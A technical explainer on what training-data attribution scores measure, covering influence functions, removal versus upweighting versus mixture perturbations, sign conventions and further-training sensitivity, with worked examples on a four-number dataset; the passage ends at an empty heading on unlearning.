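# What data attribution scores mean: removal, upweighting, mixture and unlearning

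## What a data attribution score measures

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method gives each training example a number, called an attribution score, for its effect on one chosen behaviour of the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses as debugging models, choosing better training data, and crediting or paying the data's rights holders. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds a safety use, which is finding the documents behind harmful content, stereotypes and factual errors.

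Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) report one such error in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a language model on 365 million web passages and gave it the unfinished sentence "Présent is in the following language:". The model output "English" instead of the reference answer, French. To find the source of the error, they used their own method, TrackStar, which compares how training on different texts would change the model's parameters. The third passage on TrackStar's list was mostly a repeated website notice that an entry is available only in English or some other language. The passage does not mention the word "présent". It may have made the model more likely to output "English" for any question about languages.

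BM25 is a standard search formula that uses only the text. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. For about 5,400 factual queries of this kind, scored for the correct answer, BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

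*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares the training texts that four attribution methods returned for the same correct output. A small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts had written a sentence describing ancient Rome as a civilization centred on the city. BM25 returned the article on the culture of ancient Rome, TrackStar returned a list of rulers in the British Isles, and the other two methods each returned a different article. We can't call any of the four the source until we decide whether a source is a text that states the answer or a text without which the model would have answered differently.

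### Vocabulary and notation

The training set consists of n examples, z₁ to zₙ. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text. The model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the example z. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. A token given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small. The parameters it ends with are written θ̂.

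The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient. If the gradients of two texts point in similar directions, a small training step on one also lowers the loss on the other, so the similarity of their gradients can serve as a crude attribution score.

The crude score leaves out the effect of the rest of the training set. The Hessian, H, accounts for this effect. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes the curvature of the loss around θ̂. In directions of high curvature, a small change in the parameters sharply raises the loss on the training set, so the other examples limit how far a single example can move the parameters. In a flat direction, one example can move them a long way. *Understanding Black-box Predictions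 via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which adapted a tool from robust statistics to modern machine learning, describes the inverse of the Hessian as capturing the "resistance" of the other training points.

The query, q, is the input or output whose behaviour someone wants to explain. For a language model, it is usually a prompt and an answer, which may be false. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold. Koh and Liang built their method on a counterfactual about how a model's predictions would change if it had been trained without a particular data point.

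### Three choices behind every score

That question leaves a good deal open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an attribution score has a definite meaning only after three choices: a behaviour measure B, the quantity to track on the query; a perturbation, the imagined change concerning example zₖ; and a training process, the procedure that turns the perturbation into a changed model with parameters θₖ. They then define the influence of zₖ on the query as

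I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ̂) ]

Influence is the expected difference in behaviour between the counterfactual model and the factual one. The E denotes an average over the randomness in training. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models if the order of the examples or the random starting values differ, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to this randomness.

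Suppose that the model's loss on the answer "English" is 1.2, and that retraining without the repetitive notice raises it to 1.5. The notice then scores +0.3, with loss as the behaviour measure and removal as the perturbation. Removing it lowers the probability of "English" from about 0.30 to 0.22. An example is called helpful if training on it lowers the query's loss, and harmful if training on it raises the loss. These terms describe only how well the model fits the query, so a "helpful" example can make a false answer more likely, as the notice does here.

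The sign of the score also depends on the perturbation. Giving the same passage extra weight would lower the loss on "English", so the score would be negative. Sindlinger and colleagues note this flip between their own formula, which measures the effect of removal, and that of Koh and Liang, which measures the effect of added weight. Some methods drop the sign. Berdoz and colleagues rank examples by the absolute value of a change in loss, so their list mixes examples that make the output more likely with examples that make it less likely. Readers need to know which convention a table uses to interpret a positive score.

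**The behaviour measure.** Most work measures a model's behaviour by its loss on the query. Alternatives include a logit, the raw score a model gives one possible answer before converting scores into probabilities, and a margin, the lead of one answer over its strongest rival. The choice matters because a loss over a whole response averages many tokens, and the token of interest may be only one in fifty. Li and colleagues studied corrupted training responses to school science questions. In one response, about the length of a car key, the explanation correctly says that two inches is the better estimate, but the selected option is "2 feet". Other corrupted responses pair a correct choice with an irrelevant explanation. In their experiments, measures based on the answer letter mostly found the wrong answers, while a loss restricted to the explanation was better at finding the irrelevant explanations.

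**The perturbation.** Five kinds cover most of the field.

- In leave-one-out removal, one deletes the example, trains again and records what changed.
- In upweighting, the example counts for slightly more during training, as if a small fraction of a second copy had joined the set.
- A mixture perturbation gives the example a larger share of a fixed total, so that every other example loses a little.
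- In further training, one takes the finished model and trains it a little longer, with and without the example; the single extra step of Chang and colleagues is a simple version.
- In unlearning, one pushes the finished model to fit chosen data worse, usually with steps that raise the loss on them.

**The training process.** The same perturbation can lead to different models. After giving an example more weight, one could retrain from scratch, let the existing model settle into its new optimum nearby, or take a single gradient step and stop. Li and colleagues sort the common families of methods by all three choices:

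| Method | Behaviour measure | Perturbation | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | A simple readout of the query's features | Add an artificial loss | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Upweight the example | One step |
| Trajectory-based methods | Query loss | Upweight the example | Effects added up along the training run |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Upweight by a vanishingly small amount | Re-optimization near the finished model |
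| Leave-one-out removal | Any behaviour of the query | Remove the example | Retraining |

No two rows match in full.

### Different quantities, or one quantity with error

Studies have long found that attribution methods disagree. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found only a modest correlation between rankings by similarity and rankings by gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) still found low agreement between families of methods on current language models. The disagreement can be large for a single document. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026), BM25 ranked an irrelevant document about Scrum, a way of running software projects,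 third out of 100,000 for a query about opening locked doors, while an influence method ranked it 9,772nd.

Researchers commonly attribute such gaps to approximation error, which Li and colleagues think is often premature. Nearly every practical method does introduce some error, because retraining a large model once per training example is infeasible and the method has to approximate. But Li and colleagues separate the estimand, the exact quantity a score is meant to equal, from the estimator, the method that approximates it. The three choices determine the estimand. Two methods may then disagree because they have different estimands, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch, or because they share an estimand and at least one estimates it inaccurately, which is approximation error. Li and colleagues found both in experiments on small models, where exact values can be computed.

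The two diagnoses call for different responses. Under pure mismatch, both rankings can be exactly right, so more computing power will not bring them together, and averaging them gives a number with no clear meaning. The remedy is to decide which counterfactual matters and discard the scores that describe another. For example, a publisher who wants to know whether a model would still recite a passage if it had never been in the training set needs an estimate of removal. Even a precise estimate of the effect of one extra training step would not answer that question.

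Better curvature estimates or a few actual retraining runs can help reduce approximation error. But disagreement between two methods does not show which one is wrong. Finding out requires a reference computed with the same behaviour measure, perturbation and training process. If a one-step score matches full retraining poorly, the cause could be approximation error or a difference in what the two measure.

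The distinction has a weakness, because one can construct a counterfactual that almost any score answers exactly. Li and colleagues themselves prove this for feature similarity. The inner product of two feature vectors equals, up to a constant, the change in a simple linear readout after one step on an artificial loss that ignores the training example's label. The proof is sound, but no developer trains a model that way, and few people would care what happened if one did. So finding an estimand that fits a method is not enough to show that the method is free of error. The estimand has to be chosen first, based on the purpose of the inquiry.

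In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of loss can greatly change a document's rank. They taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. One true source document ranked 582nd of 1,000 when scored with gradients of the ordinary training loss, but first when scored with gradients of a different loss, the negative log-odds of each token. The ranks differ because the ordinary gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to a token, and the log-odds gradient does not. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore has only a hundredth as much weight in the ordinary score as in the log-odds score.

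The ordinary score accurately describes the effect of one more training step, because a model that already knows a fact has little left to learn from the document that taught it. Removing that document can still have a large effect, since a model that had never seen it might not know the fact at all. On a separate benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that switching to log-odds improved results in retraining tests for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9-fold. The same change can therefore make a score a worse estimate of the effect of further training but a better estimate of the effect of removal.

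## Removing, upweighting and mixing in an example

Influence functions give the rate at which a model changes as one example gains weight. To estimate the effect of removing the example, they multiply that rate by the change in its weight. The rate is exact for a simple, fully trained model, but the removal estimate is an extrapolation. It can get the direction of the effect wrong, even in a dataset of four numbers.

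### From extra weight to a change in the query's loss

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the training set. The trained parameters θ̂ minimise it, so its slope there is zero in every direction: ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Koh and Liang add a small multiple ε of one example's loss and minimise

R(θ) + ε L(zₖ, θ)

The slope of this new objective must be zero at its own minimum, θ̂(ε):

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zₖ, θ̂(ε)) = 0

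When ε is small, the new minimum lies a short distance Δ from the old one. Over a short distance, a gradient changes by roughly the curvature times the distance. Applying this to both terms gives

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(zₖ, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(zₖ, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

where ∇²L(zₖ, θ̂) is the curvature of the example's own loss. The first term is zero. The product of ε and Δ is negligible, because Δ is itself about as small as ε. That leaves ε ∇L(zₖ, θ̂) + HΔ ≈ 0. Solving for Δ and dividing by ε gives the response of the parameters:

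dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

The minus sign is there because extra weight moves the parameters against the example's gradient, in the direction that fits the example better. The inverse Hessian accounts for the resistance of the other examples. To get from the parameters to the query, one multiplies by the gradient of the query's loss:

dL(q, θ̂)/dε = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

The superscript T means the two sides combine into a single number. If that number is negative, giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss.

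The derivation assumes the average loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network generally doesn't meet this assumption.

To test what each part of the formula contributes, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They left out the inverse Hessian and scored the training images for a test image of a 7. Every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful. This was inevitable because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative inner product. With the full formula, many of the harmful images were themselves 7s. One was so different from the test image, by the model's measure, that training on it made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Koh and Liang also tried leaving out the factor that reflects how badly the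 model fits each training image, which led them to overestimate the influence of many images that the model already classified well.

### Removal as a negative change in weight

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss. Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's term and leaves the other losses, summed and divided by n. Retraining without the example would divide the same sum by n − 1, but dividing by a different constant does not move the minimum. Removal is therefore upweighting by −1/n, and multiplying the two derivatives by −1/n gives the estimates for removal:

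change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

The factor of −1/n is why the sign flips between the two scores.

These estimates extend a straight line from the current weight down to zero, but the true path can be curved. For example, take the training set 1, 2, 3, 10 and a model that always predicts its single parameter t. Let the loss on a number x be ½(t − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the fitted value of t is 4. The gradient of the loss on x is t − x, and the curvature is 1 for every example.

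At the fitted mean of 4, the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its upweighting derivative is +6. Removing the number changes its weight by −1/4, so the estimated shift is −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 3, is 2.

The estimate of −1.5 differs from the true change of −2 because the derivation dropped a small term. The number 10 contributes a quarter of the total curvature, so removing it leaves a curvature of 3/4 instead of 1, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives −2. For the mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true change, an error of only 0.1% when n is 1,000. In a model with many parameters, the error can be larger even with a large training set, because one unusual example can supply most of the curvature in some direction, and removing it leaves that direction almost flat.

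The error can be worse for the query's loss, because that loss is also curved. Suppose the query is 3.2. At the fit of 4, its loss is ½(0.8)² = 0.32 and its gradient is 0.8. The upweighting derivative of the query's loss is then 0.8 × 6 = +4.8, so extra weight on 10 raises the loss. The linear estimate of the change in loss from removing 10 is −4.8/4 = −1.2. That would bring the loss to −0.88, but a squared error can't be negative. Removing 10 actually moves the fit to 2 and raises the loss to ½(1.2)² = 0.72.

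| Copies of 10 in the training set | Fit | Loss at 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| One | 4.0 | 0.32 |
| Two | 5.2 | 2.00 |

Removing 10 and duplicating it both increase the query's loss. As the weight on 10 decreases, the fit falls from 4 and reaches 3.2 when 10 has lost about 47% of its weight. After that the fit drops below 3.2, and once 10 has lost more than about 84% of its weight, the loss is higher than it was at the start.

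Including the number 10 in the training set helps, because it lowers the loss from 0.72 to 0.32, but increasing its weight slightly would raise the loss. The upweighting derivative correctly gives the effect of small changes in weight, not the effect of including the example.

### Hampel's mixture definition

Influence functions originated in robust statistics, where statisticians used them to find out how far a few bad records could throw off an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies the influence curve, which the abstract describes as essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as a functional. A functional here is a rule T that takes a whole distribution of data and returns an estimate, as the mean does.

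Let P be the distribution that gives each training example a weight of 1/n, and let δ_z be a point mass, a distribution with all its weight on the single example z. A mixture perturbation moves a share s of the total weight onto z and shrinks every existing weight by the factor 1 − s. *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex* (2026) writes out the classical definition and credits it to Hampel:

IF(z) = limit, as s shrinks to 0, of [T((1 − s)P + sδ_z) − T(P)] / s

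Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference*, interprets this quantity as the effect of a tiny contamination at z, per unit of contamination. For a mean, it is the distance from the old mean to the contaminating value, so 10 has an influence of 10 − 4 = 6 on the fit, and 1,000 would have an influence of 996. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) gives the same rule for a distribution of outliers, with their mean in place of the single value. An outlier's influence on a mean has no upper limit, which is why robust statisticians prefer estimators whose influence is bounded. Avella-Medina uses the largest possible influence to decide how much random noise to add to a published estimate, so that the estimate reveals little about any one person's record.

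The value of 6 matches the upweighting derivative, but the two paths differ away from the starting point. Upweighting 10 by ε gives a fit of (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which is a curve. Moving a share s onto 10 gives (1 − s) × 4 + s × 10 = 4 + 6s, which is a straight line.

Removal also lies on the mixture path, at the point where the example's weight is zero. Its weight along the path is (1 − s)/n + s, which is zero when s = −1/(n − 1). Every other example then has a weight of 1/(n − 1). For the four numbers, s is −1/3, so the fit moves by 6 × (−1/3) = −2. The linear estimate of the shift is exact in this case.

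Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) prove a general result behind this in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*. Suppose the loss is an average over separate examples, and a mixture perturbation is applied with the parameters held fixed. The change in the gradient, divided by s, is then the same at removal, where s = −1/(n − 1), as in the limit of small s. Extrapolating from small s to removal therefore adds no error to the gradient. The formula can still be wrong because it holds the curvature fixed, and removing an example usually changes the curvature. This error doesn't arise for the mean, because all its examples have the same curvature.

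Using the exact shift in the fit makes the estimate for the query worse here. Multiplying the query's gradient of 0.8 by the true shift of −2 predicts a fall in loss of 1.6, which is further from the truth than the earlier prediction of 1.2. Getting the right answer requires calculating the query's loss at the new fit instead of extrapolating from its gradient.

### When the two derivatives agree

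The general response to a mixture perturbation follows from the same steps as before. The data part of the objective becomes (1 − s) times the average loss plus s times the loss on zₖ. A penalty on the parameters, if there is one, keeps its full strength. Setting the slope to zero and taking the limit of small s gives

dθ̂/ds = −H⁻¹ [∇L(zₖ, θ̂) − ḡ]

where ḡ is the average gradient of the data losses at θ̂, and H now includes the curvature of the penalty. Subtracting ḡ accounts for the weight that every other example gives up. A mixture perturbation therefore compares an example with the average example.

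When there is no penalty and training is complete, θ̂ minimises the average data loss, so ḡ is zero and the mixture response equals the upweighting response. This is why the two derivations often give the same formula. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) starts from the mixture definition and arrives at −H⁻¹ times the gradient, and Deng and colleagues prove that the two match up to a constant. In this case the two paths also pass through the same models, because upweighting by ε and then rescaling all the weights to sum to one gives a mixture with share s = ε/(1 + ε).

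The mixture definition also covers models for which upweighting has no clear meaning because the loss doesn't have a separate term for each example. In Cox regression, a standard model of survival times, the term for a patient who dies compares that patient with everyone still under observation, so one patient can appear in many terms. Deng and colleagues handle such cases by taking the gradient of the loss on the full dataset, subtracting the gradient on the dataset without the example, and applying the inverse Hessian.

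They compared the resulting scores with the results of retraining. On two medical datasets with Cox regression, the correlations were 0.997 and 0.943, almost as high as those between two separate rounds of retraining. On two tasks of ranking items for a search query, the correlations were 0.823 and 0.906, while separate rounds of retraining correlated at 0.999. The method was still useful on the ranking tasks, but randomness in training cannot explain its remaining error.

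### A penalty that reverses the sign

Most models do not meet the conditions for agreement. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters, known as regularisation, to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. With the same four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 10, adding the penalty ½t² to the average loss moves the minimum to t = 2, halfway between the data's mean of 4 and 0, where the penalty is smallest. The curvature H is 2, with 1 from the data and 1 from the penalty.

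The number 3 has gradient 2 − 3 = −1 at the fit, so its upweighting derivative is −(−1)/2 = +0.5. The average data gradient is 2 − 4 = −2, so the mixture derivative is −(−1 + 2)/2 = −0.5. Both derivatives are exact, but giving the number 3 more weight raises the fitted value under upweighting and lowers it under mixing.

The penalty has the same effect as adding four extra observations of zero. The fit is 2, the mean of the eight numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Upweighting the 3 adds more of it to these numbers, which raises the fit because 3 is above 2. A mixture perturbation leaves the four zeros alone and changes only the proportions of the real data. The real data have a mean of 4, so giving the 3 a larger share lowers that mean and therefore the fit.

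Removal also has two versions, depending on whether the remaining weights are renormalised. Deleting the number 3 and keeping all four zeros leaves a total of 13 spread over seven numbers, so the fit falls to 13/7, or 1.857. This is upweighting by −1/4, with the other examples keeping their weights of 1/4. Renormalising raises those weights to 1/3, so that the data again have a total weight of one against the penalty. This has the same effect as deleting one of the zeros as well, which spreads the total of 13 over six numbers, so the fit rises to 13/6, or 2.167.

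The training recipe determines which answer describes a real retraining run. If a program averages the loss over the examples it receives and adds a penalty of fixed strength, deleting the number 3 and rerunning it gives 2.167. If the program instead adds a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses, the result is 1.857. A statistician who treats the penalty as prior evidence would also get 1.857, because removing an observation doesn't weaken the prior.

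Renormalising can also change whether removing a number raises or lowers the loss on that number. With 3 as the query, the loss starts at ½(1)² = 0.5. Removal without renormalising raises it to 0.65, as expected. Removal with renormalising lowers it to 0.35, so the model fits 3 better after training without it. This happens because the remaining data have a higher mean, which partly offsets the penalty's pull towards zero.

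The same comparison for all four numbers shows a regular pattern. The derivatives are rates of change in the fit, and the removal columns give its exact shifts from 2.

| Example | Upweighting derivative | Removal without renormalising | Mixture derivative | Removal with renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.143 | −1.5 | +0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | +0.333 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.143 | −0.5 | +0.167 |
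| 10 | +4.0 | −1.143 | +3.0 | −1.000 |

Every mixture derivative is exactly 1 less than the upweighting derivative beside it. In general, the gap is H⁻¹ḡ, which does not depend on the example, so the two derivatives rank the training examples in the same order for any one query. Someone who only wants the top ten examples by signed score can use either.

The choice between upweighting and mixing matters to anyone who needs the zero point. The number 2 has no effect on the fit under upweighting but a clear effect under mixing. Ranking by absolute value puts it last under upweighting and third under mixing, ahead of 3. The upweighting derivatives add up to 4, while the mixture derivatives add up to zero, as Avella-Medina notes they must on average for estimators of this kind. A scheme that paid contributors in proportion to their scores would need a different scale for mixture scores, because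 it would otherwise have to divide by a total of zero.

**Where the penalty goes.** Koh and Liang avoid the disagreement by folding any regularisation penalty into the loss L of each example, as they explain in a footnote. The number 3 then has the loss ½(t − 3)² + ½t², and its gradient at the fit is −1 + 2 = +1. Its upweighting derivative becomes −0.5, the same as the mixture derivative. This is equivalent to pairing each example with one of the extra zeros, so that removing the example also removes its zero. A program that includes the penalty in the Hessian but leaves it out of the example's gradient will return +0.5 instead, so two implementations of the same published formula can give opposite signs.

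**Replacing one example with another.** Koh and Liang also consider changing an example, for instance by correcting its label. They move a small weight from the old version z to the new version z′, and the response is −H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]. The total weight on the data stays fixed, so the placement of the penalty makes no difference. In the regularised case, moving weight from 10 to 3 changes the fit at a rate of −3.5. The rate is +1 when the weight moves from 1 to 3, +0.5 from 2 to 3, and 0 from 3 to itself. A mixture perturbation averages over all possible replacements, so the mixture derivative for 3 is the average of these four rates, −0.5.

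A model whose training stopped early also has a nonzero average gradient, even without a penalty. Koh and Liang analyse a single Newton step from such a model, which is a jump to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. They find that the step consists of a constant part, which is the same for every example, plus ε times the usual upweighting response. They drop a term proportional to ε times the average gradient, which is small when training is nearly complete.

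The dropped term can matter if training stops further from the minimum. Suppose that training on the four numbers, now without a penalty, stops at t = 2.5 instead of at the minimum, 4. The usual formula gives a derivative of +0.5 for upweighting the number 3. Because the loss here is quadratic, a Newton step lands exactly on the minimum, which is (4 + 3ε)/(1 + ε) after upweighting. At ε = 0, that minimum moves at a rate of −1, which is also the mixture derivative. The usual formula therefore gets the sign wrong for upweighting, the change it is meant to describe. The same happens for any number between 2.5 and 4.

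### Signs and scales in published formulas

Two papers may report different scores for the same perturbation. The unregularised example with 10 in the training set and 3.2 as the query shows how much the scores can differ.

Koh and Liang's printed formula, the upweighting derivative, gives +4.8, but their case studies report the negative of this quantity, so that positive means helpful. In one case study, a model predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. Koh and Liang filtered the training data until it contained only four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones.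 A reader who interpreted these scores using the printed formula's sign would wrongly blame the error on the child who had not been readmitted.

The removal formula of Sindlinger and colleagues has no minus sign and gives −4.8. It also omits the factor of 1/n, so its result is only proportional to the estimated effect of removal. In their experiments, they also scale the gradients to unit length, which turns the score into a similarity between −1 and 1. This score can rank examples, but it no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

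*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between upweighting, removing and adding an example. It studies how to choose, for robots that learn from demonstrations, which ones to discard and which new ones to add. It multiplies the upweighting derivative by −1/n to estimate the effect of leaving an example out, and by +1/n to estimate the effect of adding a new one. The leave-one-out score for the number 10 is −1.2.

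The linear estimates for adding and removing an example differ because they start from different models. With only 1, 2 and 3 in the data, the fit is 2 and the upweighting derivative for 10 is 8, so the estimated shift from adding 10 is 8/3, or about 2.67. The true shift is 2. Removing 10 also shifts the fit by 2, but the estimate for removal was 1.5. The linear estimate is therefore too large for adding 10 and too small for removing it.

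Statistical texts may include the minus sign in the matrix. Avella-Medina writes the influence function as M⁻¹Ψ, where Ψ corresponds to the gradient and M is minus the average derivative of Ψ, so the formula agrees with −H⁻¹ times the gradient. The scale can also differ. Deng and colleagues review a version that sums the losses instead of averaging them. This makes the Hessian n times as large, so the derivative for the number 10 is +1.2 instead of Koh and Liang's +4.8.

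Li and colleagues handle this variety with one rule, that a positive score means the stated perturbation raises the behaviour measure. They flip the signs of existing methods' scores where necessary. This makes scores comparable, but flipping the sign of an upweighting derivative does not give the true effect of removal. For the number 10, the flipped and rescaled score is −1.2, while the actual change in loss is +0.40.

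A score's sign has the opposite meaning when higher values of the behaviour measure are better than when the measure is a loss. Agia and colleagues measure a robot's expected return, which is higher when the robot succeeds more often. A positive leave-one-out score on that measure means the robot would do better if trained without the demonstration.

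## Further training and unlearning a finished model

Leave-one-out removal requires the original training program and enough computing power to run it again. Many people who study a model have neither. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may never have published the training code or the intermediate versions. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) consider someone who has only the finished model and its training data. They argue that attribution then has to measure how sensitive the finished model is to an example, because this person can't go back and find out what the example contributed to it.

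A document can contribute a lot to a model that then shows very little sensitivity to it in further training. Once the model has learned a fact, leaving out the document it learned the fact from may make no difference, because nothing in the other documents would cause the model to lose the fact. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example.

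### The further-training standard

Wei and colleagues propose a gold standard for sensitivity. Take two copies of the finished model. Train one a little longer on the full training set and the other on the same data without zₖ, then compare their losses on the query:

score = E[ L(q, θ̂ + Δ₋ₖ) − L(q, θ̂ + Δ) ]

Here Δ is the change in the parameters from further training on all the data, and Δ₋ₖ is the change when the example is left out. A positive score means the example is helpful, because the query's loss is higher without it.

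Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original model, corrects for incomplete convergence. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so any further training changes the model. In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 and no penalty, training might stop at 2.5 on its way to the mean of 4. With a step size of 0.1, one more step on all four numbers moves the fit to 2.65. A step without the 3, with the other weights unchanged, moves it to 2.6375. Compared with the starting point, leaving out the 3 seems to raise the fit by 0.1375, but the extra step on all four numbers raises it by 0.15. Compared with the other copy, leaving out the 3 lowers the fit by 0.0125.

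Wei and colleagues correct for random order by repeating the further training with the data in many different orders and taking the average, E, of the differences.

The formula does not fix how long the further training should last, and the length can change the sign of the measured effect. In the example, the copy trained without the 3 has the lower fit for the first eight steps and the higher fit from the ninth step on, because the 3 pulls the fit up while it is below 3 and pulls it down once it is above 3. The copy trained with the 3 settles at 4, and the copy trained without it settles at 4.333. Wei and colleagues leave the right length as an open question. Too little further training may produce no measurable effect, and too much may produce a result that no longer describes the original model.

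For a strictly convex loss, further training to convergence reaches the same minimum as retraining from scratch, so the sensitivity and contribution questions have the same answer. But a neural network's loss can have many minima, and further training may stay near the one where it began.

### Deriving the gradient dot product

Further training is expensive because it requires separate runs for every example. For a short run, a formula can replace it. Close to θ̂, the training loss is nearly a straight slope. A slope has no lowest point, so Wei and colleagues add a penalty on the length of the move and minimise

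∇R(θ̂)ᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

The solution is Δ = −(1/λ)∇R(θ̂), an ordinary gradient step with step size 1/λ. Leaving out zₖ takes its share out of the average gradient:

Δ₋ₖ = −(1/λ) [∇R(θ̂) − (1/n)∇L(zₖ, θ̂)]

Subtracting Δ cancels the average gradient, which is why the result holds even for a model that has not converged. What remains is (1/λn)∇L(zₖ, θ̂). Multiplying by the query's gradient gives

score ≈ (1/λn) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ∇L(zₖ, θ̂)

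This is the gradient dot product, the simplest gradient similarity score. The derivation shows that it estimates the effect of leaving the example out of one small step.

If the derivation keeps the curvature of the training loss, (H + λI)⁻¹ replaces 1/λ, where I is the identity matrix. This gives the influence function with damping λ. Wei and colleagues also keep the term that Koh and Liang dropped for models that stopped early. The term adds ∇²L(zₖ, θ̂)Δ to the example's gradient, and the sum approximates the gradient the example would have after further training. For the fit that stopped at 2.5, the usual formula predicts that removing the 3 lowers the fit by 0.125. With the extra term, it predicts a rise of 0.25, much closer to the true rise of 0.333. Wei and colleagues still leave the term out of their main experiments, to match existing methods.

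### How well gradients predict further training

Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient-based methods with actual further training. They used four tabular datasets (concrete strength, energy efficiency, credit and income), the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and the sentiment-labelled sentences of SST-2. The models were small networks for the tables, a ResNet-9 for the images and a fine-tuned BERT for the text. They left out training examples one at a time, 100 from each table and 50 each from CIFAR-10 and SST-2. For each case, they used 100 random seeds to vary the data order. The SST-2 runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

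They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The gradient dot product started with some of the highest similarities of any method but lost accuracy as further training continued, as expected of a formula that assumes the parameters move a short distance in a straight line. Influence functions computed with iterative solvers held steady or improved, but in the main runs they never reached the early peak of the first-order scores.

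The steadiness depends partly on the optimizer. When Wei and colleagues did the further training with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, the influence functions' similarity on the concrete and energy data also peaked and then declined. The lower peak may depend partly on damping. Raising the damping term λ improved the influence functions' similarity, and the researchers did not find the best value. As λ grows, the Hessian matters less and the damped formula approaches the gradient dot product.

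A method's name is a poor guide to what it computes. DataInf, for example, is an influence function method that simplifies the inversion of the curvature matrix, but its scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the gradient dot product and decayed in the same way.

Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On SST-2, almost all the further-training scores were close to zero, with one or two large values at either end. The same two training fragments, "a fresh infusion" and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", were the most influential of the 50 for nearly every test sentence. On CIFAR-10, there were some large positive scores and few large negative ones. The gradient scores did not reproduce these lopsided patterns well.

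The further-training scores were informative on the SST-2 text data, even though the formulas approximated them badly. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the left-out examples and checked how well the scores separated flipped from unflipped examples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores reached 0.995 on SST-2, compared with 0.758 on the credit data and 0.627 on the income data.

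Averaging over seeds raised the agreement in every case, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds. Wei and colleagues first corrected for the extra training by subtracting the loss of the copy trained on all the data, but this left a bias that varied over time on two datasets. For the main results, they instead subtracted the mean loss of all the leave-one-out copies. This makes the scores for each query add up to zero, as mixture derivatives do, so a positive score means only that an example is more helpful than the average left-out example.

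Wei and colleagues tried leave-one-out retraining from scratch on two datasets, concrete and energy, and the same gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results on both. Scores that estimate sensitivity well can therefore be very poor estimates of contribution.

### Unlearning an example by gradient ascent

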